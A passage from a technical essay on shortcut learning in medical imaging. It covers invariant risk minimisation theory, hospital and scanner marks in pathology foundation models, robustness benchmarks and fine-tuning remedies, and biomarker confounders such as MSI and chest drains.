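Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with six spurious dimensions. When the spurious correlations reversed, IRM usually did about as badly as ordinary training if it had six or fewer environments, but far better with seven or more. They also found that IRM was unstable to train and often learned the same solution as ordinary training unless they tuned it carefully.

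### Fifty spurious dimensions

With 50 independent spurious dimensions, the developer needs at least 51 sufficiently different hospitals. The theorem doesn't quantify the harm of having fewer, but we can calculate it for a simple case. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 at every hospital and the true sign is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that each hospital's spurious means form a vector of length 3, at right angles to every other hospital's vector. With E hospitals, the best mixture that passes the condition has a mean of 3/√E in diseased patients, so it gets weaker as hospitals are added. At most 50 vectors in 50 dimensions can be at right angles to one another, so the 51st hospital's vector can't be at right angles to all the others, and I assume that adding this hospital leaves no mixture that passes.

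| Training hospitals | Accuracy at those hospitals | At a new hospital where the mixture is uninformative | At a new hospital where it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 58% | 3% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 82% | 69% | 54% |
| 50 | 79% | 72% | 64% |
| 51 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Most of the benefit arrives well before the 51st hospital, so the theorem does not mean that 50 hospitals are no better than two. That benefit comes from the averaging rather than from IRM, since ordinary training of a linear classifier gives exactly the same model in this example with up to 50 hospitals. The published chest X-ray experiments that pooled collections used between two and five.

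### Getting by with fewer

The figure of 51 depends heavily on the assumptions. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) does not use IRM's objective. For each diagnosis, its method computes the average image features at each hospital. In Rosenfeld's model, these averages can differ between hospitals only along spurious dimensions, so the method deletes the dimensions along which they differ and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest.

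With E hospitals, each diagnosis supplies E − 1 independent differences. If k is the number of diagnostic classes, counting "healthy" as one, there are k(E − 1) differences in all, and the method needs at least d of them:

$$E \ge \lceil d/k \rceil + 1$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Two classes would normally halve the requirement. In Rosenfeld's model they don't, because the healthy averages are mirror images of the diseased ones and add no new information. Wang and colleagues also give a version that compares the spread of the features instead of their averages. It needs only two hospitals, provided the spurious noise differs between them. For 50 spurious dimensions the requirements are:

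| Assumption | Hospitals needed |
|---|---|
| Two classes, mirror-image averages | 51 |
| Two classes, no mirror symmetry | 26 |
| Ten classes, no mirror symmetry | 6 |
| Spurious noise differs between two hospitals | 2 |

The number of hospitals needed for the same 50 dimensions ranges from 2 to 51, and nobody can tell from a set of X-rays which row applies. The ten-class row also assumes that every class reveals new spurious dimensions and that each patient belongs to one class, although findings on a chest X-ray often occur together.

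*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the spurious features vary together in a randomly different pattern at each hospital. Its algorithm works in rounds, each with a new group of hospitals, and keeps only the features whose joint spread within each diagnosis matches across the group. Each round removes a constant fraction of the dimensions, so the number of hospitals needed grows with the logarithm of d instead of with d itself. The result leaves out constants, so it doesn't give the number needed for 50 dimensions. Ordinary training and IRM can still fail on the same data with d hospitals or fewer.

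Both methods treat whatever varies between hospitals as spurious. This is risky when the disease itself looks different from hospital to hospital, as in Gao and colleagues' lymph-node slides, because removing every difference could also remove part of the tumour's appearance.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on real data consisting of bird photographs, celebrity faces and text. On the bird photographs, where the background is the confounder, the method raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary network from 62.9% to 82.5%. But the two "environments" were land and water backgrounds, so the researchers had already labelled the confounder. Simply reweighting the training images using those labels gave 87.7%.

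### Models that can recognise the hospital

Real image features are not linear functions of a few hidden quantities, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for the non-linear case is more pessimistic. They construct a model that ignores spurious features on images close to those of the training hospitals and uses them on all other images. With 50 spurious dimensions and one reasonable choice of what counts as "close", it differs from a truly invariant model on at most 0.2% of training images. At a hospital where the means of the spurious features are far enough from those at every training hospital, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every image. If the spurious links also reverse strongly enough there, it can be wrong more than 95% of the time.

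This proves that such a model exists and that IRM's practical penalty for it is very small, but not that training would produce it. I still take the result seriously for medical images, because a much simpler model avoids the penalty in the same way.

In the example of hospitals A and B, with their date stamps and prevalences of 80% and 20%, a classifier can use the stamp and the sign as features. Every image with stamp A comes from A, so B's patients have no bearing on what the classifier should do with that stamp. A classifier that stores one set of probabilities for A and another for B is therefore the best possible at both hospitals. It satisfies the IRM condition, but it is the shortcut the developer wanted to remove. Fifty more hospitals with readable stamps would not change this. Rosenfeld's linear theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the same prevalence everywhere.

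The general reason, according to Kamath and colleagues, is that the condition compares hospitals only on feature values that occur at more than one of them. Compton and colleagues could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the embeddings of disease models, so hospitals may share very few feature values in real X-rays.

### Whether the hospitals differ enough

A hospital D with means of 1.0 and 1.0 would add nothing to A and B in the table of spurious features, because its sum is also 2.0. A hundred hospitals anywhere on the line between A and B would add nothing either. Real hospitals may well vary in similarly limited ways, because they buy scanners from the same few manufacturers and follow similar rules about who gets a portable X-ray.

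Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, in a linear model, a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones, and the number of images needed falls with the square of a measure of diversity. If the environments don't differ in their spurious features at all, even unlimited data may not be enough. They also construct cases in which two environments contain sufficient information but no fast algorithm can extract it, assuming that a related search problem is hard. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that medical images resemble them.

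Similarity between hospitals can also help. If all hospitals, including future ones, differ in only three ways, the developer has to deal with three dimensions instead of 50. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models also requires more environments as the number of dimensions grows, but they call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. The coloured digits had only one spurious feature, so Rosenfeld's count would also suggest two environments. Their simulation with ten unstable features and three environments is more informative. IRM recovered the right weights more accurately than ordinary training did, although the environments differed only in a single noise level.

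Kamath and colleagues asked when invariance across the training environments guarantees invariance elsewhere. Suppose that a few underlying quantities determine how hospitals differ, that all the probabilities depend on these quantities analytically (a strong form of smoothness), and that there are only finitely many possible images. Then almost any two hospitals are enough for the ideal form of IRM to identify every invariant predictor.

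Without that smoothness, even infinitely many hospitals may not be enough. In one counterexample, the true sign is wrong 10% of the time at every training hospital, while the confounder's error rate ranges from 0 to 30%. At hospitals outside that range, the confounder's error rate stays at 30%, but the true sign's error rate changes and eventually approaches 100%. The developer could not have predicted this change from the training data. A milder version could occur in medicine if, for instance, all the training hospitals see advanced disease and a screening clinic then uses the model on early cases.

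The practical form of IRM can fail even when the training hospitals contain the necessary information. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the sign is wrong 10% of the time, while the confounder is wrong 20% of the time at one hospital and 25% at another. At a new hospital where the confounder is wrong 90% of the time, the ideal form of IRM has a squared loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical form. Adding more hospitals, however many, does not change the practical form's answer as long as the confounder is wrong less than 28% of the time at each.

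The hardest number to supply for any of these formulas is d. Counting the confounders on a list like the one for chest X-rays doesn't give it, because a new scanner might change one feature of a network's embedding or hundreds, and two confounders might change the same one. A developer can, however, measure how much the hospitals differ. Zhou and colleagues suggest finding each embedding feature's correlation with the diagnosis at every hospital and recording the gap between the highest and lowest. If the median gap is close to zero, the hospitals are probably too alike for invariant learning to work. A large gap is less conclusive, since A and B differ widely on both brightness and drains, yet invariant learning still fails to remove the sum of the two.

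## Pathology foundation models trained on very large slide collections

The largest test of more data as a remedy has been in pathology. The largest chest X-ray study described so far, by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, used 610,000 images. Virchow2, a model for analyzing microscope slides, was trained on 3.1 million slides cut into about 1.9 billion small tiles.

A slide here means a scanned image of a thin slice of tissue. A pathology foundation model turns each tile of that image into an embedding. A hospital that wants to detect cancer in lymph nodes, for example, then trains a small classifier on those embeddings and usually leaves the large model unchanged. If the embeddings encode which laboratory made the slide, every classifier trained on them can use that information as a shortcut. Developers had reason to hope that a model trained on slides from enough laboratories would learn to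 ignore differences between laboratories.

### How a slide gets its hospital's mark

To make a digital slide, a laboratory preserves the tissue in a chemical fixative, slices it, dyes it and scans it. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Laboratories use different fixatives, slice thicknesses and batches of dye, and their scanners differ in colour, resolution, compression and image-processing software.

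In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines, which kept the tissue and dye identical. They compared the embeddings from 13 pathology models and one network trained on everyday photographs. Most models' embeddings changed markedly with the scanner. Classifiers built on these embeddings ranked patients about equally well on every machine, but the predicted probabilities shifted. With a fixed threshold, the same patient could therefore test positive on one scanner and negative on another, and a developer who checked only the AUROC would not notice.

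Even slides from one hospital differ from each other. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) studied prostate biopsies from nine patients at the same Dutch hospital. Using embeddings from seven different models, they could identify which of the nine slides a single tile came from 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Some of this must be real biology, since patients' tissue differs. But classifiers that graded the cancer were also 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on new slides than on new tiles from slides used in training.

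Training without labels tends to preserve such marks. Most of these models use DINOv2 or a related method, which trains the network to produce matching embeddings for two differently cropped and altered views of the same tile. The training doesn't use the patient's diagnosis, so any feature the two views share is useful. A tumour cell may appear in one crop and not in the other, while the dye and the scanner affect every pixel of both. Randomly recolouring the crops makes colour a less reliable cue but doesn't change sharpness, compression or the thickness of the slice. Adding slides from more laboratories doesn't solve the problem either, because the marks still help the network match views.

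It is debatable whether representing the hospital a slide came from is a fault, since images really do differ between hospitals and a general-purpose model is supposed to represent real differences. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) reject this defence in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They argue that hospitals also differ in their patients, so the parts of an embedding that represent the hospital probably overlap with the parts that represent disease, and nobody can remove one afterwards without affecting the other.

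### When a classifier relies on the mark

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine models in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* Eight were trained on between about 6,000 and 1.5 million slides, and one on 400,000 individual tiles. Using features from any of the models, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which of two Dutch hospitals a lymph-node tile came from. For most models, it could also tell which of five sources a lung cancer tile came from with over 90% accuracy. The features of newer models, which were trained on more data, generally contained stronger signs of a tile's source.

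They then checked whether a tumour classifier would use the mark. They trained it on 30,000 lymph-node tiles from the two hospitals, half of them showing tumour, and varied how many of the tumour tiles came from each hospital. In every test, all the tumour tiles came from one hospital and all the normal tiles from the other, with the hospitals' roles reversed from the most extreme training set.

As with X-rays, balancing the training data kept the classifier from relying on the confounder. Accuracy was above 90%, although the hospital was as easy to identify from the embeddings as before. Accuracy fell substantially when 83% of one hospital's training tiles showed tumour, compared with 17% of the other's. When hospital and diagnosis coincided completely, it fell to between 20% and 50%, or lower, which is worse than guessing. Kömen and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely on the hospital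 signal because it is easy to find in the embeddings, even where the tissue would be a better guide.

The newer models were slightly more robust than the older ones in the intermediate cases, even though their embeddings carried a stronger hospital signal. How easily the hospital can be identified from an embedding is therefore a poor guide to how much that signal will harm performance. Its strength relative to the disease signal matters more.

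### The Robustness Index

De Jong and colleagues proposed a way to measure that comparison. A good embedding places similar tiles close together, so they look at each tile's k nearest neighbours (they use 50) and count how many share its diagnosis and how many share its hospital. With y for the diagnosis and c for the medical centre, the *Robustness Index* is

$$R_k = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with } y_j = y_i}{\text{number of neighbours with } c_j = c_i}$$

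where both counts cover all tiles i. Above 1, diagnosis shapes the neighbourhood more than the hospital does.

PathoROB, a later benchmark from a team that included de Jong, uses the same name for a different formula. This formula ignores neighbours that match the tile in both diagnosis and hospital, or in neither, because they can't be used to tell which factor brought them close. The score is the share of the remaining neighbours that have the same diagnosis but come from another hospital, so it runs from 0 to 1.

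Suppose the tile shows a tumour from hospital A, and two models give it these ten nearest neighbours:

| Neighbours | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 5 | 5 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 1 | 3 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 3 | 1 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 1 | 1 |
| Original index | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| PathoROB index | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The original ratio includes the five tumour tiles from hospital A in both its numerator and its denominator, which pulls it towards 1 and makes models look more alike than they are.

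De Jong and colleagues applied the original index to ten models, using 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.20. Phikon-v2, trained on about 58,000 slides, scored 0.74. A linear classifier identified the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

When a nearest-neighbour classifier confused breast and colon cancer, the misleading neighbours also tended to come from the same medical centre as the tile being classified. With five centres, this would happen 20% of the time by chance. For Phikon-v2, it happened more than 95% of the time among the closest misleading neighbours.

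A model's embeddings can also contain little information about the medical centre because they contain little information of any kind. De Jong and colleagues included a small model designed to be robust, whose embeddings identified the medical centre only 69% of the time but also identified the cancer type only 49% of the time.

### PathoROB and the correlation with training data

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark of tiles from 34 medical centres covering 28 biological classes, such as tumour and normal tissue. None of the 20 models they evaluated was fully robust. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, classifiers could identify the hospital a tile came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal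 because the tile came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training.

Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). Other groups that ran the benchmark got a similar range. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) measured 0.469 for Phikon-v2, 0.858 for Virchow2 and 0.886 for GenBio-PathFM, a newer model.

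A correlation of 0.692 is evidence that models trained on more data tend to be more robust, but it is weak evidence that the additional data causes the robustness. For twenty independent models, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.35 to 0.87, but several of these models come from the same developers, so they aren't independent. Training set size is also confounded with other factors, because developers with the most slides usually have the resources for larger networks and longer training, and they may collect from more laboratories or choose better augmentations. Isolating the effect of size would require training the same network by the same recipe on nested subsets of one collection, from ten thousand slides to a million.

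### A margin for every tile

A pooled score also does not show which tiles are affected. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to a model's score on Camelyon, PathoROB's collection of 20,400 lymph-node tiles from two Dutch hospitals, and that different models were scored on different tiles. The benchmark looks at only 11 neighbours of each tile, and most tiles are left out because all 11 match them in both diagnosis and hospital.

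Their replacement, CRoMa, searches as far as it needs to. For each tile i, it finds the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from another hospital and calls their average distance d_SO ("same, other"). It then finds the five nearest tiles with another diagnosis from the same hospital and calls their average distance d_OS. Tiles from the same slide don't count. The margin is

$$\text{CRoMa}(i) = \frac{d_{OS}(i) - d_{SO}(i)}{d_{OS}(i) + d_{SO}(i)}$$

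If a tumour tile lies 0.30 from tumours at the other hospital and 0.20 from healthy tissue at its own, its margin is (0.20 − 0.30)/0.50 = −0.2. A negative margin means that the hospital affects the tile's position more than the diagnosis does.

Grisi and colleagues calculated the margins for 20 tile models. The hospital was easy to recognise with all of them: a nearest-neighbour classifier got it right between 91% and 100% of the time. The share of tiles whose margin was zero or negative, which they call confounder-dominated, varied enormously. Here are nine of the 20, with a general-purpose network for comparison:

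| Model | Training slides | Parameters | Hospital recognised | Confounder-dominated tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 1.13 billion | 93% | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 632 million | 96% | 12.9% |
| H0-mini | 6,093 | 86 million | 93% | 18.0% |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 86 million | 95% | 22.5% |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 1.1 billion | 98% | 35.4% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 1.1 billion | 99% | 47.0% |
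| UNI | 100,000 | 307 million | 100% | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 307 million | 100% | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 307 million | 100% | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | none (everyday photographs) | 86 million | 91% | 34.5% |

Virchow2 and CONCH tied for the highest median margin, 0.20. At that margin, healthy tissue from the same hospital is 1.5 times as far from a typical tile as tumour tissue from the other hospital. Hibou-L had a median margin of −0.44, which means tumour tissue from the other hospital was about 2.6 times as far away as healthy tissue from the same hospital.

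The margins also predicted shortcut use. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis, then measured the share of its above-chance accuracy that each classifier lost. Models with higher median margins lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. The correlations were weaker (0.64 to 0.85) at hospitals that had supplied no training data, perhaps because the unfamiliar slides also affected accuracy.

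Camelyon is the hardest of the three. On the other two, only one of the 40 median margins was negative, but the worst tenth of tiles was still confounder-dominated on average for every model. Four models that produce one embedding for a whole slide did no better as a group, and only one had a positive median margin on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres.

### What more slides and larger models bought

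The table of models doesn't look like a straightforward return on data. GenBio-PathFM and Prov-GigaPath had almost the same number of slides and parameters, yet the second had five times as many confounder-dominated tiles. GenBio-PathFM and Hibou-L both learned at least partly from slides supplied by HistAI, and they are at opposite ends. DINOv2-B, which had never been trained on pathology slides, had a smaller share of confounder-dominated tiles than 12 of the 20 pathology models. (It was also the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue, though still right 92% of the time.)

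Across all 20 pathology models, the number of training slides and the median margin on Camelyon have a rank correlation of only about 0.2. Leaving out Hibou-L and the smaller Hibou-B doubles it to 0.4, so with only 20 models the result depends heavily on which ones are included. Both values are compatible with the figure of 0.692, because PathoROB averages over several datasets and covers a different group of models. Slide counts can also be misleading. H0-mini was trained directly on only 6,093 slides, but it was trained to imitate H-optimus-0, which had used 500,000.

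Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of the differences in recipe:

| Older and newer model | Training slides | Confounder-dominated tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow, Virchow2 | 1.5 million, 3.1 million | 22.1%, 12.9% |
| H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 | 500,000, over 1 million | 31.5%, 21.9% |
| UNI, UNI2-h | 100,000, over 350,000 | 65.1%, 37.0% |
| Phikon, Phikon-v2 | 6,000, 58,000 | 90.5%, 93.2% |

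In three of the four pairs, the later model did better, which is stronger evidence that more data helps than the correlation is. But Virchow2's developers also changed the training method and added images at several magnifications, and UNI2-h has more than twice as many parameters as UNI. Phikon-v2 was trained on nearly ten times as many slides as Phikon and did slightly worse. Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relation between a model's robustness to scanners and its size, age or training data.

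The variety of training data may matter more than the quantity. BIFOLD reports that the models that did best on PathoROB were larger models trained on more diverse data and models trained on images paired with text. CONCH, an image-and-text model, matched Virchow2's median margin with less than a hundredth of the slides. A plausible explanation is that captions usually describe the tissue and not the scanner, so learning to match images with captions trains a model to represent what a pathologist would mention. No one has isolated this effect from the other differences between these models. Thiringer and colleagues also found that scanner changes affected image-and-text models less, but these models were not among the best at predicting tumour grade and biomarkers.

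The number of parameters seems to matter even less. Hibou-L is more than three times the size of Hibou-B and had more confounder-dominated tiles (99.3% against 73.7%). H0-mini is less than a tenth of the size of the model it was trained to imitate and had fewer such tiles (18.0% against 31.5%).

*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested 12 pathology models and two older convolutional networks under 11 kinds of image change, including noise, blur, rotation and altered stains, using software to find the version of each change that hurt the classifier most on each image. Robustness correlated only weakly to moderately with the number of parameters (0.15 to 0.55, depending on the dataset) and stopped improving beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. In a second test, where the training images were unlike the test images, the correlation was 0.22 and not statistically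 significant.

These tests don't measure hospital marks directly. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust models to the Warwick group's image changes, yet 93% of its Camelyon tiles were confounder-dominated. A model can tolerate noise and rotation and still sort tiles by hospital, so robustness to image changes isn't evidence of robustness to hospital differences.

### Correcting the colours

*Stain normalisation*, the standard remedy in pathology, recolours every image to resemble a reference before it reaches the model. Reinhard's method matches the average and spread of the colours to those of the reference, while Macenko's estimates the two dyes separately and replaces each with the reference version.

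In 2024 experiments by Kömen and colleagues, stain normalisation made the hospital harder to recognise with every model. For most models, however, a linear classifier could still identify where a slide came from with over 80% accuracy for the five lung cancer sources (down from over 90%) and over 97% for the two lymph-node hospitals (down from nearly 100%). Normalisation lowered the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers more, which suggests that it removed the most prominent differences between hospitals and left subtler ones that a trained classifier could still find.

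Normalisation had a similar effect on diagnosis. It raised tumour classification accuracy when hospital and diagnosis were strongly linked, but accuracy stayed far below the level reached with balanced data. When the link was complete, the classifier did worse than guessing even with normalisation.

*Colour augmentation* randomises the colours during training instead of making them uniform. It worked well in the lymph-node experiment by Gao and colleagues, but they were training a classifier for a single task and had chosen the augmentation to match that task's main confounder. A user of a finished foundation model can no longer change what it learned to ignore. Ebbert and Della Corte fed seven finished models tiles with heavy changes to colour, noise and orientation all at once, and accuracy on new slides fell for six of them.

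Training a small add-on to a foundation model with strong augmentation may reduce the dataset-specific information in its embeddings. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* and found fewer signs of such information. However, recolouring images does not address differences in sharpness or compression between scanners, and it may obscure colour differences that matter for diagnosis.

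### Correcting the embeddings

*Batch correction* adjusts the embeddings, not the image. In the simplest version, the developer subtracts each hospital's average embedding from the embedding of each of that hospital's tiles. If a scanner shifts every embedding by the same amount, the subtraction removes the shift exactly.

Subtracting each hospital's average embedding goes wrong when the hospitals have different patients. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, and hospital B's scanner adds 3. If 80% of tiles are tumour at hospital A and 20% at B, the averages are 0.8 and 3.2. After subtraction, healthy tiles are at −0.8 for A and −0.2 for B, and tumour tiles are at 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. This removes the scanner's effect, but tiles with the same diagnosis now differ by 0.6 between hospitals, because the averages also depended on how many tiles were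 tumour. This is the overlap that de Jong and colleagues warned about. A developer can allow for it when the diagnoses are known, but not for new patients, whose diagnoses the model is supposed to find.

Kömen and colleagues found that similar corrections considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors on PathoROB but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte reported that performance still dropped across medical centres even when stain normalisation and batch correction were used together.

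### Fine-tuning on matched slides

The newest remedy briefly retrains the foundation model to give the same tissue the same embedding regardless of stain or scanner. An earlier version, described in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025), changed only the task classifier. It added a term to the classifier's training loss that rewarded agreement between images of the same tissue from different scanners. This reduced scanner bias, but a developer would have to repeat it for every new task.

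In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, reported fine-tuning ten foundation models. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and it rose for every model:

| Model | Average index before | Average index after | Camelyon before | Camelyon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
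| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |

Fine-tuning improved Phikon-v2's score by more than the original gap between it and Prov-GigaPath, which was trained on three times as many slides. None of the Camelyon hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. Phikon still scored poorly, at 0.244, which means that about three quarters of its informative neighbours on Camelyon were tiles from the same hospital with a different diagnosis.

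Filiot and colleagues also report a 43% gain in performance on other tasks, but that figure is based on the models' ranks, and their scores changed much less. On 63 slide-level tasks, including tumour grading, genetic markers and survival, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. All ten models got better at detecting microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some colon cancers that affects treatment, and their average AUROC for it rose from 0.855 to 0.891. For HER2 status in breast cancer, five models improved and five got worse. Agreement with pathologists on prostate cancer grade changed by less than one point in either direction. The fine-tuning therefore removed much of the hospital's influence with little or no loss in diagnostic performance, but it didn't make the models much better at diagnosis on these benchmarks.

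The company released two of the ten fine-tuned models. As of September 2026 its preprint did not describe the method, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which presents an open alternative called SPECTRA. SPECTRA uses a public set of tissue samples from 46 organs and other tissue types, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. For a tile in one combination of stain and scanner, the model has to pick out the matching tile from 900 tiles in another combination. All 900 share the same stain and scanner, so the model has to choose by the tissue. The number of values trained is less than 5% of the number in the model, and the best versions appeared after 100 to 200 training steps.

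SPECTRA raised the index of all seven models tested. Phikon-v2 went from 0.470 to 0.836, UNI2-h from 0.757 to 0.907 and Virchow2 from 0.861 to 0.909, close to what Filiot and colleagues had achieved. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. But the models also improved on 38 slide-level tasks that played no part in that decision, with each model's average AUROC rising by 0.009 to 0.038.

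On one set of tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, accuracy scores fell after fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five points on average. Each source code in that collection stands for one institution and one cancer type, so a model that can identify a tile's source can use it to predict the cancer type. The lower scores may mean that the models had stopped using this shortcut, in which case the earlier scores were inflated. They may also mean that the fine-tuning removed useful biological information. Matching tiles with different stains come from neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells, so the training could teach a model to ignore small but real differences. Testing the models on the same cancers from institutions outside the collection could help separate the two explanations.

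The predicted probabilities also became less accurate for four of SPECTRA's seven models and five of Filiot and colleagues' ten. Shifted probabilities were the main harm that Thiringer and colleagues found when they changed the scanner, so a hospital that adopts a fine-tuned model would still need to check its thresholds on its own slides.

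## Confounders that accompany the disease

Fine-tuning on matched slides can remove a scanner's effect on the images because a laboratory can scan the same tissue twice. Other confounders come from the patient's disease or its treatment. A tumour with one mutation often has a second, and a patient with a collapsed lung often has a chest tube to treat it. These links recur at nearly every hospital, so adding data from more hospitals does little to weaken them.

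### Predicting one mutation from another

The choice of cancer drug often depends on a *biomarker*, such as a mutation in a particular gene, which laboratories normally find by testing the tumour's DNA. Several groups have trained models to predict biomarkers from ordinary stained slides, which are cheaper. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such models in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026). They studied 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (The Pathologist, 2026).

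The example in the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) is BRAF, a gene that helps control cell growth. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. MSI tends to go with a recognisable tissue pattern, so a model can learn to spot MSI and predict a BRAF mutation from it. Suppose 1,000 colorectal tumours divide as follows (the numbers are invented):

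| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 75 | 75 |
| No MSI | 50 | 800 |

A model that identifies MSI perfectly and predicts BRAF status from MSI alone has an AUROC of 0.76 on all 1,000 tumours. Its AUROC is 0.50 within both the MSI group and the remaining tumours, because it gives every tumour in a group the same score. Testing within subgroups therefore reveals a shortcut that is not apparent from the overall AUROC.

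Dawood and colleagues ran this kind of test on subgroups such as only high-grade breast cancers or only MSI tumours. The University of Warwick reports that accuracy "fell substantially" but gives no figure. The Pathologist reports that models for predicting MSI also did worse when the researchers grouped colorectal tumours by other molecular features linked to MSI.

In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 731 patients to predict many genetic changes at once, and tested it on 645 patients from other cohorts. Its AUROC for BRAF mutations was 0.78. Among patients without microsatellite instability (MSI), AUROCs for the mutations examined were only about 0.60 to 0.70. The model tended to score BRAF too low in mutated tumours without MSI and too high in unmutated tumours with it. For KRAS,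 whose mutations are less common in MSI tumours, the errors were in the opposite direction.

Gustav and colleagues also trained a version that did not predict MSI. Its AUROC for BRAF fell only from 0.83 to 0.82 in one cohort and from 0.77 to 0.76 in another. The tissue pattern linked to MSI remains in the images without MSI labels, and it still helps predict BRAF. In 2023, *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* described the prediction of MSI and BRAF as clinical-grade and that of KRAS, NRAS and PIK3CA as insufficient. The BRAF predictions may have done well partly because BRAF mutations so often accompany MSI.

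A lower score within a subgroup doesn't always mean the model relied on a shortcut. Tumour grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. If a mutation makes the tissue look more abnormal, grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade discards real evidence of the mutation. Subgroups can also be small. Gustav and colleagues had 39 BRAF-mutated tumours without MSI in their test set.

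Grade is also a useful baseline. The University of Warwick says the AI systems predicted biomarkers with just over 80% accuracy on "certain prediction tasks", which it doesn't name, compared with about 75% from grade alone. Pathologists already record grade, so on those tasks the model would add only about five percentage points. The comparison doesn't prove that the models used grade, because two methods with similar accuracy can be right about different patients. Testing within each grade is a more direct way to check, and The Pathologist reports that performance fell there too.

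### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a collapsed lung, or *pneumothorax*, air is trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays as a bright line that is usually easier to see than the faint edge of the lung.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) discovered the problem by reviewing a model's mistakes. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall score mostly measured performance on patients who had already been treated, although an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

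*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* repeated the test with models trained on between 4,000 and 24,000 images from the CheXpert collection. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. None of the images without a pneumothorax had a drain, and the researchers varied only whether the pneumothorax images had one. These are the AUROCs:

| Training images | CheXpert, drains | CheXpert, no drains | NIH, drains | NIH, no drains |
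|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.768 | 0.644 |
| 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

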